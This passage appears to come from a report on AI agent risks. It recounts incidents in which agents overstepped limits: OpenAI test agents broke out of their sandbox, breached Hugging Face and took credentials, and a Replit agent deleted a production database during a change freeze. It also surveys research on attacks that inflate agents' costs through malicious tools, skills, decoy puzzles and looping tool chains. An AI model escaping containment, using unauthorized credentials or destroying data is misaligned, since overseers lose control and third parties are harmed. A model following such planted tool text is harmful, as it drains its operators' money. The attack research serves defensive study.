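GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but it held back mostly because it expected the attack to be too difficult. This is worrying because it might do worse where attacking is easier. The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging, but those models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead be too high. In 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network.

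The newer models had higher rates in Anthropic's own replica of the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was again true. The difference between 30% and roughly 1% for the same models shows how much these figures depend on the scenario.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

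The agents in the OpenAI case had to get past working barriers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which agents exploit software flaws to retrieve a flag. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it. The agents worked in isolated environments without general internet access, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards. They had shared credentials for an internal service that supplied software packages. That service could reach the internet and had security flaws that nobody knew about.

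The agents exploited those flaws to get online on July 8. They targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of answers to their tasks. They ran code on 41 of its production servers by using further flaws and login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed on the web. OpenAI reports in its technical account that they also took internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

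This is the clearest case of agents crossing a boundary they knew about. One agent wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then noted that its goal was still the solution. Many of the agents kept going because they misunderstood the test. Most already had the correct flag, but they had read a public description of the test and thought they also needed to show that they had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had found it, so the days of intrusion gained them nothing.

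Impossible tasks made things worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. (A later section covers how agents influence each other.)

OpenAI had people on call and several chances to notice the problem, but this did little good because they didn't understand what the agents were doing. An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the test but advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to that decision and to the other outside services that the agents entered. The package service broke down on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and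 restarted the tests three days later. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, after another alert and four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

### Deleted data and an outage

The same conditions can arise in ordinary work, where the goals are less dramatic. Digitalis, in a discussion of AI governance, cites a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. The agent had been explicitly told to change nothing further without permission, but it still had the access it needed to delete the database, and nothing forced it to wait for approval. Digitalis gives only a brief second-hand account, which doesn't establish whether the agent misread the instruction or disregarded it.

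Two events from OpenAI's technical account are also relevant, though both took place in its research environment. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent had no instruction to attack anything, but it tried to break into the internal package service to get online, and failed.

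In the other event, on July 4, the agents used the package service so heavily that it became unavailable, and OpenAI had to take it offline. Nobody had set out to overload it. A company whose agents share an order database could lose access to it in the same way.

### How often agents overstep

AISI had left the internet open and turned off the filters. That explains why the attack was possible and why nothing blocked it, but not why a model with a task on a simulated network started deceiving a stranger without being told to. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the result "entirely unsurprising" given those conditions, which is a fair objection to treating the incident as a forecast.

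The incidents show that agents overstep, but not how often they do so in everyday workflows. The 8% rate (10 of 122 runs) comes from a test that was sometimes misconfigured and in which the task was to break into something. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other internal work, and found no further incidents as severe as its four. However, the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed an agent that broke a rule inside a closed system, as the payment agent does when it splits an invoice.

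Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the cybersecurity filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Those filters are less likely to stop the payment agent from making two payments of 4,000 euros, because they are designed to detect cyberattacks and the payments are ordinary calls to a tool the agent is allowed to use.

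## Why the cost of a run grows faster than its length

An attacker can run up a company's bill without making the agent break any rules. The payment agent could read only genuine invoices, file only correct payments and still cost many times what it should, because the host runs the model on the whole history at every step and the provider charges for all of it each time.

### The cost of keeping the history

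Let P be the number of tokens in the starting prompt (the instructions, tool descriptions and task), T the average length of a tool result, and N the number of calls to the model. The first call processes P tokens. The second processes P + T, the third P + 2T, and the last P + (N − 1)T. The total input for the run is therefore

N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and notes that the provider bills for the history whether the host resends it or the provider stores it. The formula understates the total because it leaves out the model's own replies, which also stay in the history.

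Suppose the payment agent starts with 3,000 tokens.

| Calls to the model | Average tool result | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (an ordinary run) | 2,000 tokens | 48,000 tokens |
| 20 | 2,000 tokens | 440,000 tokens |
| 40 | 2,000 tokens | 1,680,000 tokens |
| 20 | 10,000 tokens | 1,960,000 tokens |

A run that reaches the 20-step limit is just over three times as long as an ordinary run but processes nine times as many tokens. Raising the limit to 40 steps would allow nearly four times as many tokens as the 20-step limit does. Longer tool results can increase the total even more, since 20 calls with 10,000-token results use more tokens than 40 calls with 2,000-token results.

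The cost of a run also depends on when a long result arrives. If the agent opens a 50,000-token attachment in step 2 of a 20-step run, the attachment is included in the 18 later calls and adds 900,000 tokens to the total. The same attachment opened in step 19 adds only 50,000.

### What caching and compression save

With caching, a provider stores its processing of a piece of text and charges less when a later request repeats that text exactly. Google Cloud's *prompt caching*, a guide to using Claude models on its service, lists a 25% surcharge for storing text and a 90% discount for reusing it. The stored text expires after five minutes unless another request uses it.

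If every call in the payment run found the earlier text in the cache, the 20-call run would cost the same as about 91,000 ordinary input tokens instead of 440,000. The 40-call run would cost the same as 261,000 instead of 1,680,000. Doubling the length would then multiply the cost by 2.9 instead of 3.8, so caching slows the growth, but the cost still rises faster than the length. Newer models get larger discounts. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the price of reused text as 5% of the normal rate for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.1.

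*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching on long agent tasks with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all four became significantly cheaper to run. The most consistent savings in money and waiting time came from caching only the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. However, tool results are then still charged at full price, and they are the part an outsider can make longer. The discount also disappears if a tool takes more than five minutes to respond or the host edits earlier text.

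The host can also shorten the history. If it cut each tool result to 200 tokens once the model had used it, the 20-call run would process about 132,000 tokens even without caching. But the agent may lose information it needs later.

Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off by running 12 tasks on GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small 4. The host kept every tool result in full, deleted old results, or compressed them into short lists of facts that a program extracted. In one version of the tasks, each new result repeated the facts so far. After cache discounts, keeping everything cost 22% more than deleting old results on GPT-OSS-120B and 36% more on Mistral Small 4. It cost 21% and 30% more than compressing them. In the other version, the agent needed a separate record from each step. It solved only 2 of the 12 tasks on each model when the host deleted old results, but 10 on one model and 11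 on the other when the host compressed them.

Compression saved nearly as much as deletion and lost far less. But these tasks involved sums, sorting and votes over structured records, where a program can easily identify the facts that matter. An email thread with a supplier would be harder to compress safely. The runs also had only three tool steps, so the savings were about a hundredth of a cent per run. In longer runs, the savings should be a larger share of the bill because more calls repeat the old results.

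### Three quantities an attacker can raise

An attacker can make a run more expensive by increasing the amount of text carried forward, the amount of text generated or the number of turns. A supplier could increase the text carried forward by attaching a 60-page contract to every invoice. Requesting a detailed written explanation of each invoice line would make the agent generate more text. Output tokens generally cost more than input tokens, and the explanation then becomes part of the history too. A note saying that the remaining details are in another document would add turns.

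These increases multiply each other. If the payment run made 40 calls and each returned 10,000 tokens, it would process 7.9 million tokens, 18 times as many as the 20-call run with ordinary results.

### Denial of wallet

A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's usage-based bill. The term comes from serverless computing, in which a company uploads small programs called functions and a cloud provider runs them on demand, charging for the time they take. A flood of requests can put an ordinary server out of action, but a serverless platform adds capacity to handle the flood, so the service stays up and its owner pays for the increase.

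*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defines a denial-of-wallet attack as deliberately calling serverless functions repeatedly until the bill exhausts the victim's finances. Earlier writers had called it financial exhaustion or denial of capital. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) covers it together with economic denial of sustainability, a related term from cloud security.

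Nobody had publicly recorded such an attack in 2021, so Kelly and colleagues calculated what one might cost. If 1,000 hijacked computers each sent a service 2,000 phone photos an hour to resize, the service's owner would owe about $40,000 after a month. Requests at that pace could pass for real customer traffic, and a small company might even borrow money to serve them. The size of each request also mattered, since an image 16 times as wide took about 41 times as long to resize.

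A limit on requests or running time would cap the bill. But Kelly and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who uses up the limit blocks real customers, which turns denial of wallet into ordinary denial of service. Budgets for agents have the same problem, as a later section explains.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let people run a language model excessively and without control. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* lists denial of wallet among the harms. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth on OWASP's list of language model risks in 2025 to sixth in 2026, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

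The attack is in one respect easier against an agent than against a serverless function, where the attacker has to keep sending requests. One long document may be enough to attack an agent, because the victim's own host resends it to the model at every later step.

### Attacks through a tool the company already uses

Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the results of a tool that the company has already connected, such as an outside firm's document search. The tool keeps its name, description and input format. The attacker has no access to the host or the full history, and no login for the model provider. When a user makes an ordinary request and the agent calls the tool, the tool returns a plausible page that contains padding and suggests fetching the next one. The researchers did not estimate how often attackers gain such control, so their results cover only the damage.

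A small test with a model labelled gpt-5.5 shows the mechanism. When the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to only the first result, each of the next three calls processed about 400 extra tokens. When they padded every result, the excess rose from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent finished the task in all eight runs.

The main experiment had 243 runs on six model families: Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large, Qwen-3-235B, Nemotron-120B, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. None of these is among today's best models. The attack had six variants. The costs below use list prices and come from the 78 runs with a cost figure, including some from a small extra set on other models.

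| What the tool results do | Quantity mainly raised | Priced runs | Mean cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add padding and prompt another call | Text carried forward | 16 | $1.434 | $3.404 |
| Add padding that changes form and length | Text carried forward | 14 | $1.182 | $2.994 |
| Send the agent from tool to tool | Number of turns | 3 | $0.475 | $1.066 |
| Start small, then grow | Text carried forward | 19 | $0.526 | $0.715 |
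| Ask for long written output | Text generated | 3 | $0.290 | $0.808 |
| Grow on a schedule and offer more pages | Text carried forward | 14 | $0.342 | $1.368 |
| No attack | None | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |

For the tool-to-tool variant, the researchers also put instructions in the tool descriptions, so it needed a more powerful attacker than the others.

In the most extreme run, on Mistral-Large, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. Even so, no priced run cost more than $3.404. The ratio is so large because the test runs started with very little text. If a first call contained 100 tokens, the total would be about 1.4 million tokens, which would cost $2.86 at $2 per million. The payment agent starts with 3,000 tokens, so the same total would be only 476 times its first call.

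Runs without an attack also have high ratios, because their history accumulates in the same way. Their median ratio was between 24 and 55 for five of the six model families, and one GPT-4o run without an attack reached 209. These runs had a different task from the attacked ones, so any direct comparison is rough.

The dollar figures are more useful to a company. A few dollars on one run is a small loss, but an attacker who controls a tool can affect every run that calls it. At the mean costs in the experiment, 1,000 runs a day would cost about $820 with the attack and $14 without it. Cache discounts would reduce both figures.

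The extra cost depends heavily on how long the agent runs. Zhang and colleagues compared attacked and honest runs of four turns each, with cache discounts included. The basic padding attack raised the cost by only 25% on one provider and 31% on another. The variant that starts small barely raised it on one and lowered it by 12% on the other.

Across models and variants, the runs with more turns had higher ratios (a correlation of 0.79). All nine basic padding attacks on Llama-3.3-70B ended within two turns, with a mean ratio of 23. The variant that starts small kept the same model working for longer and reached 386. A model that gives up early therefore limits the bill, but the owner can't count on it, because the same attack on the same model often produced very different totals. (Zhang and colleagues also tested safeguards in the host, which the section on budgets covers.)

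### Making the model think for longer

An attacker can also make the model generate more text without adding turns. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for this text as output even when they hide it from the customer. A limit of 20 steps in the payment workflow would not prevent this, because a model can produce thousands of extra reasoning tokens within one step.

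In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted decoy problems in web pages and other material that a model reads while answering a question. The model works through the decoy and then answers the question as usual, so the user sees little sign of the attack. If the user has a flat-rate subscription, the company that runs the application pays for the extra reasoning.

The best decoys have many small steps that the model can check and redo. The models o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a sudoku, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In most tests, the researchers used problems about calculating the value of a series of uncertain choices. They had another model write and improve the decoys. They made a trivial detail of the answer depend on the decoy's solution so that the target model would solve the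 decoy without mentioning it.

On one set of factual questions, the attack increased o1's reasoning 13-fold, from 570 tokens to 7,150. On another, it increased it 46-fold, from 160 to 7,440. On questions that need several steps of inference, the largest increase was 12-fold, with o4-mini. Accuracy usually changed by less than ten percentage points, and sometimes improved. GPT-5's reasoning rose from 560 to 3,610 tokens on the first set. At $10 per million tokens, that raises the cost of the reasoning from about half a cent to 3.6 cents per question.

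Newer models were not more resistant to the attack. Under attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, used 1,710 reasoning tokens per question, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900. Fable 5's reasoning would cost about 20 cents per question at the $50 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give. The older o1 used more tokens than either, so token use did not rise steadily across all models.

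The researchers also attacked three coding agents by planting decoys in documentation, code and skills. Decoys in skills worked best, multiplying the amount of reasoning by 12.7 in OpenCode with Kimi K2.6, by 4.3 in Codex with GPT-5.4 and by 2.8 in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The resulting programs still passed all their tests.

Claude Code looks fairly resistant when measured by reasoning tokens, but its other output rose from about 2,500 to 10,500 tokens because the agents wrote extra files to solve the decoys. A developer who monitored only reasoning tokens would have missed most of the cost.

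*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a similar attack designed to slow agents down over many steps. A short piece of planted text leads the agent to open a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains a hard problem and an instruction to keep reasoning at length. Because the host keeps the page in the history, the instruction can affect every later step. The agents in these tests wrote out their reasoning as visible text, and Li and colleagues counted only that text.

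The tests covered agents for shopping, email and operating-system commands. The table shows the time per task before and during the main attack, with the increase in reasoning tokens in brackets.

| Model | Shopping | Email | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 to 170 s (5.1×) | 17 to 182 s (5.3×) | 20 to 200 s (5.7×) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30 to 325 s (9.7×) | 30 to 335 s (9.9×) | 38 to 360 s (10.8×) |
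| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 to 310 s (9.1×) | 28 to 320 s (9.3×) | 34 to 345 s (10.0×) |

Accuracy stayed within the range of chance variation. Qwen-2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V2-67B gave similar results, though all of these models are old or small by current standards. The delay may matter more than the money here. *OTora*'s plain-language summary calls a shopping agent effectively broken if it takes several minutes to put an item in a cart.

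Attackers with full access to the model's internals succeeded against the shopping agent 87% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B and 85% on GPT-OSS-120B. Attackers lack this access to commercial models, and success rates on GPT-3.5-Turbo were 30% to 48%. Li and colleagues tuned the attack to each task. When they reused the text planted for one shopping task on 50 others, the success rate fell to 31% on Llama-3.1-70B and 19% on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

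Finding planted text that worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo cost about $10, and improving the web page took 900 trial runs and nearly 19 million tokens. An attacker would probably spend far more on this tuning than a single slowed run costs the victim, so the attack makes more sense for someone who wants to cause delays or who can reuse the same page against many agents.

### Why amplification factors are hard to compare

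An amplification factor is resource use under attack divided by a baseline, and these studies measure different resources against different baselines.

| Study | What it counts | Baseline | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All input in the run | Input of the run's first call | 14,293 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Reasoning tokens | The same questions without a decoy | 46 |
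| Li and colleagues | Visible reasoning tokens | The same agent without an attack | 10.8 (main attack) |

An attack's multiplier depends on the baseline, so the figures don't establish that the first attack is 300 times as powerful as the second. In the payment workflow, a run with 20 calls and results of 10,000 tokens each processes 1,960,000 input tokens. That is 653 times as many as its first call, 41 times as many as an ordinary six-step run, and 4.5 times as many as a 20-call run with ordinary results.

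The factor by which an attack increases token use can mislead, even within one study. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, o1's token use rose by a factor of 13 on one set of questions and 46 on another, but the model used almost the same number of tokens under attack in both. The second factor is larger because those questions needed less reasoning without the attack. Token counts are more useful than factors to a company estimating its own exposure, because it can multiply them by its own prices and number of runs.

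## Tools and add-on skills that prolong a run while the task still succeeds

An agent's owner has a reason to inspect a run that fails or returns a wrong answer, so an attacker who wants to keep running up the bill does better if the agent finishes its work correctly. *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US nonprofit MITRE, covers directives that push an agent into needless or expensive tool calls. Several research teams have built tools and skills that trigger such calls while the user still gets the right answer, at least most of the time.

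### A result that arrives only after several calls

Suppose the payment agent checks suppliers' bank details with an outside verification service. Normally, one call returns the details. A malicious version of the service accepts the same call but returns a notice that the check is at stage one of six and a request to call again with a long code written out in full. If the agent abbreviates the code, the service returns an error and the agent has to repeat the stage. After the sixth stage, the service returns the correct bank details and the agent files a correct payment.

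Little would lead the model to refuse the extra steps. Real services also require logins, confirmations and repeated requests, and the agent needs the bank details to finish its task. The run takes 11 steps instead of six, well under the limit of 20. Someone approving the payment would see the right supplier, amount and account.

This design also gets around a common cost control, a cap on the tokens a model can write in one reply. An attack that lasts n turns can produce up to n times the cap without any single reply exceeding it. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, six turns allow 98,304 tokens, and the payment agent's full 20 steps allow 327,680. These totals don't include earlier text that is sent to the model again on later turns.

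### Tests in a simulator

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, turned ordinary MCP tools into malicious ones of this kind. Their only changes were to edit text that the model reads, such as argument descriptions and error messages, and to add rules for when the tool releases its result. The tools' names, functions and final results stayed the same. The attacker controls the tool's server but can't see inside the model or change the user's request. The attack starts only once the agent calls the tool.

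The researchers treated the wording as an optimization problem in which the attacker maximizes the average total number of tokens the model writes during a run, provided the agent still solves the task with at least a chosen probability. An automated search made one small edit at a time, tested it on a few requests and focused on the versions that did well. The search first targeted wording that kept the agent making calls through all the stages, then wording that made each call longer.

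The tests used two tool-use benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL, with 464 requests in total. The table shows the ToolBench results. The last column is the drop in speed of an unrelated, harmless job on the same hardware.

| Model | Tokens written, no attack | Tokens written, attack | Tasks solved, no attack | Long run and task solved, attack | Slowdown of another job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 98.1% | 96.2% | 53% |
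| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 94.6% | 80.5% | 61% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 95.0% | 83.1% | 38% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 90.8% | 81.2% | 41% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 86.6% | 78.9% | 45% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 90.4% | 84.3% | 65% |

The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large on BFCL, where the average rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. At $10 per million tokens, the 81,830 tokens from Llama-3.3-70B would cost about 82 cents, compared with a quarter of a cent for the 260 tokens.

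Llama solved almost as many tasks as before. The attack was less reliable for the other models, with gaps of 6 to 14 percentage points on ToolBench. The measure counts only runs that are both correct and longer, so some of the missing runs may have produced a correct answer without the extra length.

Much of the damage was possible without the search. A template that Zhou and colleagues wrote by hand made Llama write 71,032 tokens, with a success rate of 88.5%. The search mattered more for Qwen, where it raised the success rate from 51.3% to 80.5%. Zhou and colleagues also adapted the decoy puzzles of Kumar and colleagues to run over several turns, but that attack never averaged more than 15,426 tokens.

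The slowdown matters to companies that run models on their own machines or share them with others. While a model works on a request, it keeps a record of the text in the processor's memory. Ordinary requests filled less than 1% of the space for these records, while attacked requests peaked at between 35% and 74%. That left less room for other work, so a user who had never called the malicious tool could get answers at half the usual speed. Energy use in the Llama tests on ToolBench rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours.

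All of this took place in a simulator with made-up tool results, and each request needed only one tool. An agent in that position has to write out the long code itself, token by token. (The researchers also tested several detectors, which a later section covers.)

### What changed in a working agent

*Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested the same idea on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users extend with skills. The malicious skill included a small program that checked each stage and withheld the result. The skill's instructions presented the stages as a check that the data provider required. The tests used three commercial models at real prices, and the assistant had its usual tools, including a command line.

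The researchers set the skill to three strengths. Stronger settings had more stages, and the required list of numbers was 40 times as long at the strongest setting as at the weakest. The table gives the median number of input tokens over the whole run.

| Model | Ordinary request | Weakest setting | Middle setting | Strongest setting | Cost, ordinary to strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 (4.30×) | 91,556 (6.86×) | 218,697 (16.40×) | $0.019 to $0.286 |
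| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 149,523 (2.77×) | 147,991 (2.74×) | 154,844 (2.87×) | $0.008 to $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 256,792 (4.24×) | 229,354 (3.79×) | 310,394 (5.12×), task failed | $0.187 to $1.011 |

These factors are far below 658, partly because the baseline is larger. Mistral Large wrote only 87 tokens per request in the simulator, while a real OpenClaw request already contains thousands of tokens of standing instructions, tool descriptions and skills. Dong and Lu also compared the attack with an ordinary request made without the skill, so their factors include any tokens that a benign skill for the same job would have added.

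But the agents also did less of the work the attacker wanted. An agent with a command line can write a one-line program that produces a list of 2,000 numbers. DeepSeek V4 Flash did this early in the run, so its cost hardly changed when the list became 40 times as long. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote parts of the list itself before it switched to a script. Median output never exceeded 5,333 tokens, compared with at least 57,255 in the simulator.

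The attack remained harmful despite the scripts because most of the token use had moved to the input. Every stage added another call with the full history, including the skill's instructions, the scripts and the checking program's replies. Gemini's output stayed below 1,300 tokens even when its input passed 218,000. Dong and Lu also tried a version where each stage needed a new value from the previous reply, so the agent couldn't submit the same list twice. DeepSeek read the value and adjusted its script, but the extra coordination still used more input tokens than the plain version.

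Caching lowers these bills, but the dollar figures in the table don't include the discount. At the strongest setting, between 91% and 95% of the input was text the provider had already stored. If stored text cost a tenth of the normal price, the increase in input cost would fall from 2.87 to about 2.2 times for DeepSeek and from 5.12 to about 3.1 times for Claude. It would stay at 16.4 times for Gemini, because Gemini's ordinary requests benefit from the cache just as much.

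Recovery attempts also added to the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent long stretches on trial and error. At the strongest setting, it filled its context, the host replaced the older messages with a summary, and the run ended without the expected result. That run was the most expensive in the study, at just over a dollar. The agent's owner would pay for a failed run, but the attack would be easier to notice without a correct answer to hide it, and the run also displayed a recovery warning.

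### What the user can see

Someone may notice a prolonged run even when the answer is correct. In one successful run, Gemini made nine more model calls and six more tool calls than in an ordinary run, and took 56 seconds longer. A DeepSeek run made six more model calls and two more tool calls, and took 24 seconds longer.

Whether a user sees the extra activity depends on the interface. A chat window can show each tool call with its arguments, so somebody watching might wonder why the assistant is submitting a list of 2,000 numbers to fetch the news. A terminal that shows only progress messages hides the calls, and the malicious skill tells the agent to write reassuring messages. A scheduled run shows nothing while it happens, though the calls remain in the logs and usage records. Dong and Lu measured the extra activity but did not test whether people notice it. They also turned off scheduled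 runs to protect their own budget, so they did not test the setting closest to the payment workflow.

### An honest tool and an endless wait

Unlike the malicious tools described so far, those in *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) don't return false notices. The victim is a company that sells business software with a built-in agent for a flat subscription, so it pays for every token the agent uses. The attacker is a customer who is allowed to propose new tools for the agent.

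The customer submits a tool that accurately reports whether the staff directory has finished synchronizing. The tool's output contains no instruction to call it again. The customer then asks the agent to create a channel for the team and to make sure synchronization has finished before stopping. The agent can stop if the system is quiet, but on a busy system new updates keep arriving, so it keeps checking long after it has created the channel. A reviewer would see that the tool is a working status check and that the request is an ordinary instruction.

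The researchers separated these ingredients in tests with Qwen3.8-27B, which had a limit of 40 turns. The table shows median numbers of calls.

| Request and system | All tool calls | Calls to the added tool | Ended by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, updates continue | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Request to confirm, no new updates | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Request to confirm, ten updates and then none | 37 | 33 | Yes |
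| Request to confirm, updates continue | 40 | 36 | No |
| Request to confirm, tool ignores updates after the first check | 22 | 18 | Yes |

The tool did nothing until the request gave the agent a reason to use it. The last row also suggests defining "finished" by the updates that existed when the agent first asked, so that the agent can eventually stop, even on a busy system.

Yu and colleagues tested four main models on selected tasks from several benchmarks. Requests increased most on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where Claude Sonnet 5 went from 29 requests to a median of 2,722.5, or 93.88 times as many. Across five benchmarks of business tasks, the average increase (a geometric mean) was 10.3 times, ranging from 4.1 for Sonnet 5 to 19.3 for Qwen. Some of the underlying figures come from the largest recorded runs rather than typical ones.

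Many runs ended only at their limit, so the factor partly depends on how high the limit was. Qwen's calls rose from 5 to 40 under a limit of 40 turns, and from 5 to 200 under a limit of 200. In a comparison with limits of 40 turns, the median token total was 8.7 times that of a clean run, or 1.62 times by a rough estimate that counts the repeated history only once. With good caching, a provider's costs might therefore rise much less than the number of calls, though the researchers did not measure actual bills.

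The original tasks succeeded in all 24 attacked runs in that comparison, but the checks covered only those tasks, not the request about synchronization. A run that hits its limit may also end in an error, which would make the attack easier to notice. The constantly changing directory was simulated.

### Tools that send the agent in circles

In *OverServe*, the agent repeats a single check. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built tools that direct the agent to one another. An analysis tool returns text that sends the agent to a validation tool, which sends it to a refinement tool, and the last tool in the chain sends it back to the analysis tool. Each call looks like a careful next step. Other tools in the set ask for repeated confirmations or for unrequested work, such as listing edge cases.

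The 14 tools are simple, and the researchers did not use a search to optimize their wording. They mixed them with 44 normal tools in Qwen-Code, a coding agent, and ran seven programming problems on five models. MiniMax-M2 had the largest increase, from 45,900 tokens per problem to 6.5 million, or 142.4 times as many. Its average running time rose from 82 seconds to almost 38 minutes. GLM-4.6's token use rose by a smaller factor, 101, but reached 33.8 million per problem because it started higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest increase, a factor of 5.5. Sessions were limited to 1,000 turns, and a stricter limit would have reduced the largest totals.

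In a second set of tests, with a simpler agent, the task often failed. Accuracy held up better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it stayed within about 10% of normal for most models while token use rose by a factor of 2.5 to 10.8. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the accuracy of three models fell to between 3% and 9%. Lee and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics need several rounds of checking, which give the tools more chances to divert the agent or spoil a correct solution. Some runs in Qwen-Code used up their budget and produced no output. The attack is therefore much easier to miss in a question-answering service than in a coding team.

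In most combinations of model and benchmark, adding 100 normal tools to the 14 malicious ones left token use the same or raised it. For GLM-4.7 on GPQA, the factor by which token use increased rose from 6.1 to 10.8. Making the model less wordy didn't reliably prevent the increase either. The researchers blocked words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to start another round of reasoning. This shortens each step, but the malicious tools add steps, and DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15 times as many tokens on one set of mathematics problems.

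### Work for the attacker inside a legitimate call

*LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent work that the attacker wants done, whereas the extra work in the attacks above is useless to everyone. A tool performs its normal function but stores the result. It then fetches a question from the attacker's server and returns it to the agent as if it were part of the task. The agent answers the question and usually calls the tool again. The tool then sends the answer to the attacker and returns the stored result to the agent, which continues the user's task.

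The tool needs no permission beyond the network access that agents commonly have, and the attacker never obtains the victim's login for the model. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) calls the wider problem agent resource hijacking and points out that an agent can refuse to reveal a key but still use it to complete an outsider's request.

The tests used DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are all old models now. The attacker's questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the attacker got correct answers to 77.25% of them on average across three agent set-ups, while the model's developer reports 87.1% for direct use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure was only 43.6%.

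One extra question used an average of 18.62% as many tokens as the user's own request, and the attack made runs about 3% longer. Both figures are small next to the normal variation between runs. In web-browsing tasks, the attacker could have added up to eight questions to a run before the extra usage stood out. The user's tasks mostly succeeded about as often as before. One exception was the Pydantic-AI framework, where success on tasks with developer tools fell from 73% to 53%.

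A tool can also use computing power or delay a run without involving the model, so counting tokens would detect little of this. *MalTool* (2026) describes tools whose code occupies the processor or stalls the agent with long pauses. A tool that stalls the agent may still eventually return a valid result.

### How an attacker gets the tool installed

All of these attacks require the victim to have the tool and the agent to use it. Dong and Lu list four ways to deliver a malicious skill. An attacker can publish it in a registry, compromise a package that a legitimate skill depends on, copy it into the agent's local folder, or use prompt injection to make the agent write and install it.

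The first route has already worked for other kinds of malicious skill. Users can install a skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, with one command. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills target openclaw users* traced almost 7,000 downloads to a single publisher, whose skills were among the most popular on the site. *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*, by Unit 42, a security company's research team, found that some malicious skills got past automated scanners. It also reports that one publisher put the same harmful code into most of its skills to get as many installations as possible before anyone noticed.

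ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, screen new skills. By February 2026, VirusTotal (2026) had analyzed more than 3,016 skills and flagged hundreds. A language model reads each skill and summarizes what it does, including whether it runs outside code, reads sensitive data or gives the agent instructions that could lead to unsafe behaviour. A skill that requires five rounds of verification doesn't need to run outside code or read sensitive data, so the screening would have to catch it from its instructions alone.

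*OverServe* offers some evidence that scanners can miss these tools. Five scanners flagged none of its 22 tools, and reconstructions of two research detectors flagged three and one of them, respectively. But the scanners saw only the tools, not the requests that trigger them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that a tool can also work normally until many people have adopted it, then start its attack on a signal from the server. A review at installation can't catch that, because the attacker's question doesn't exist yet.

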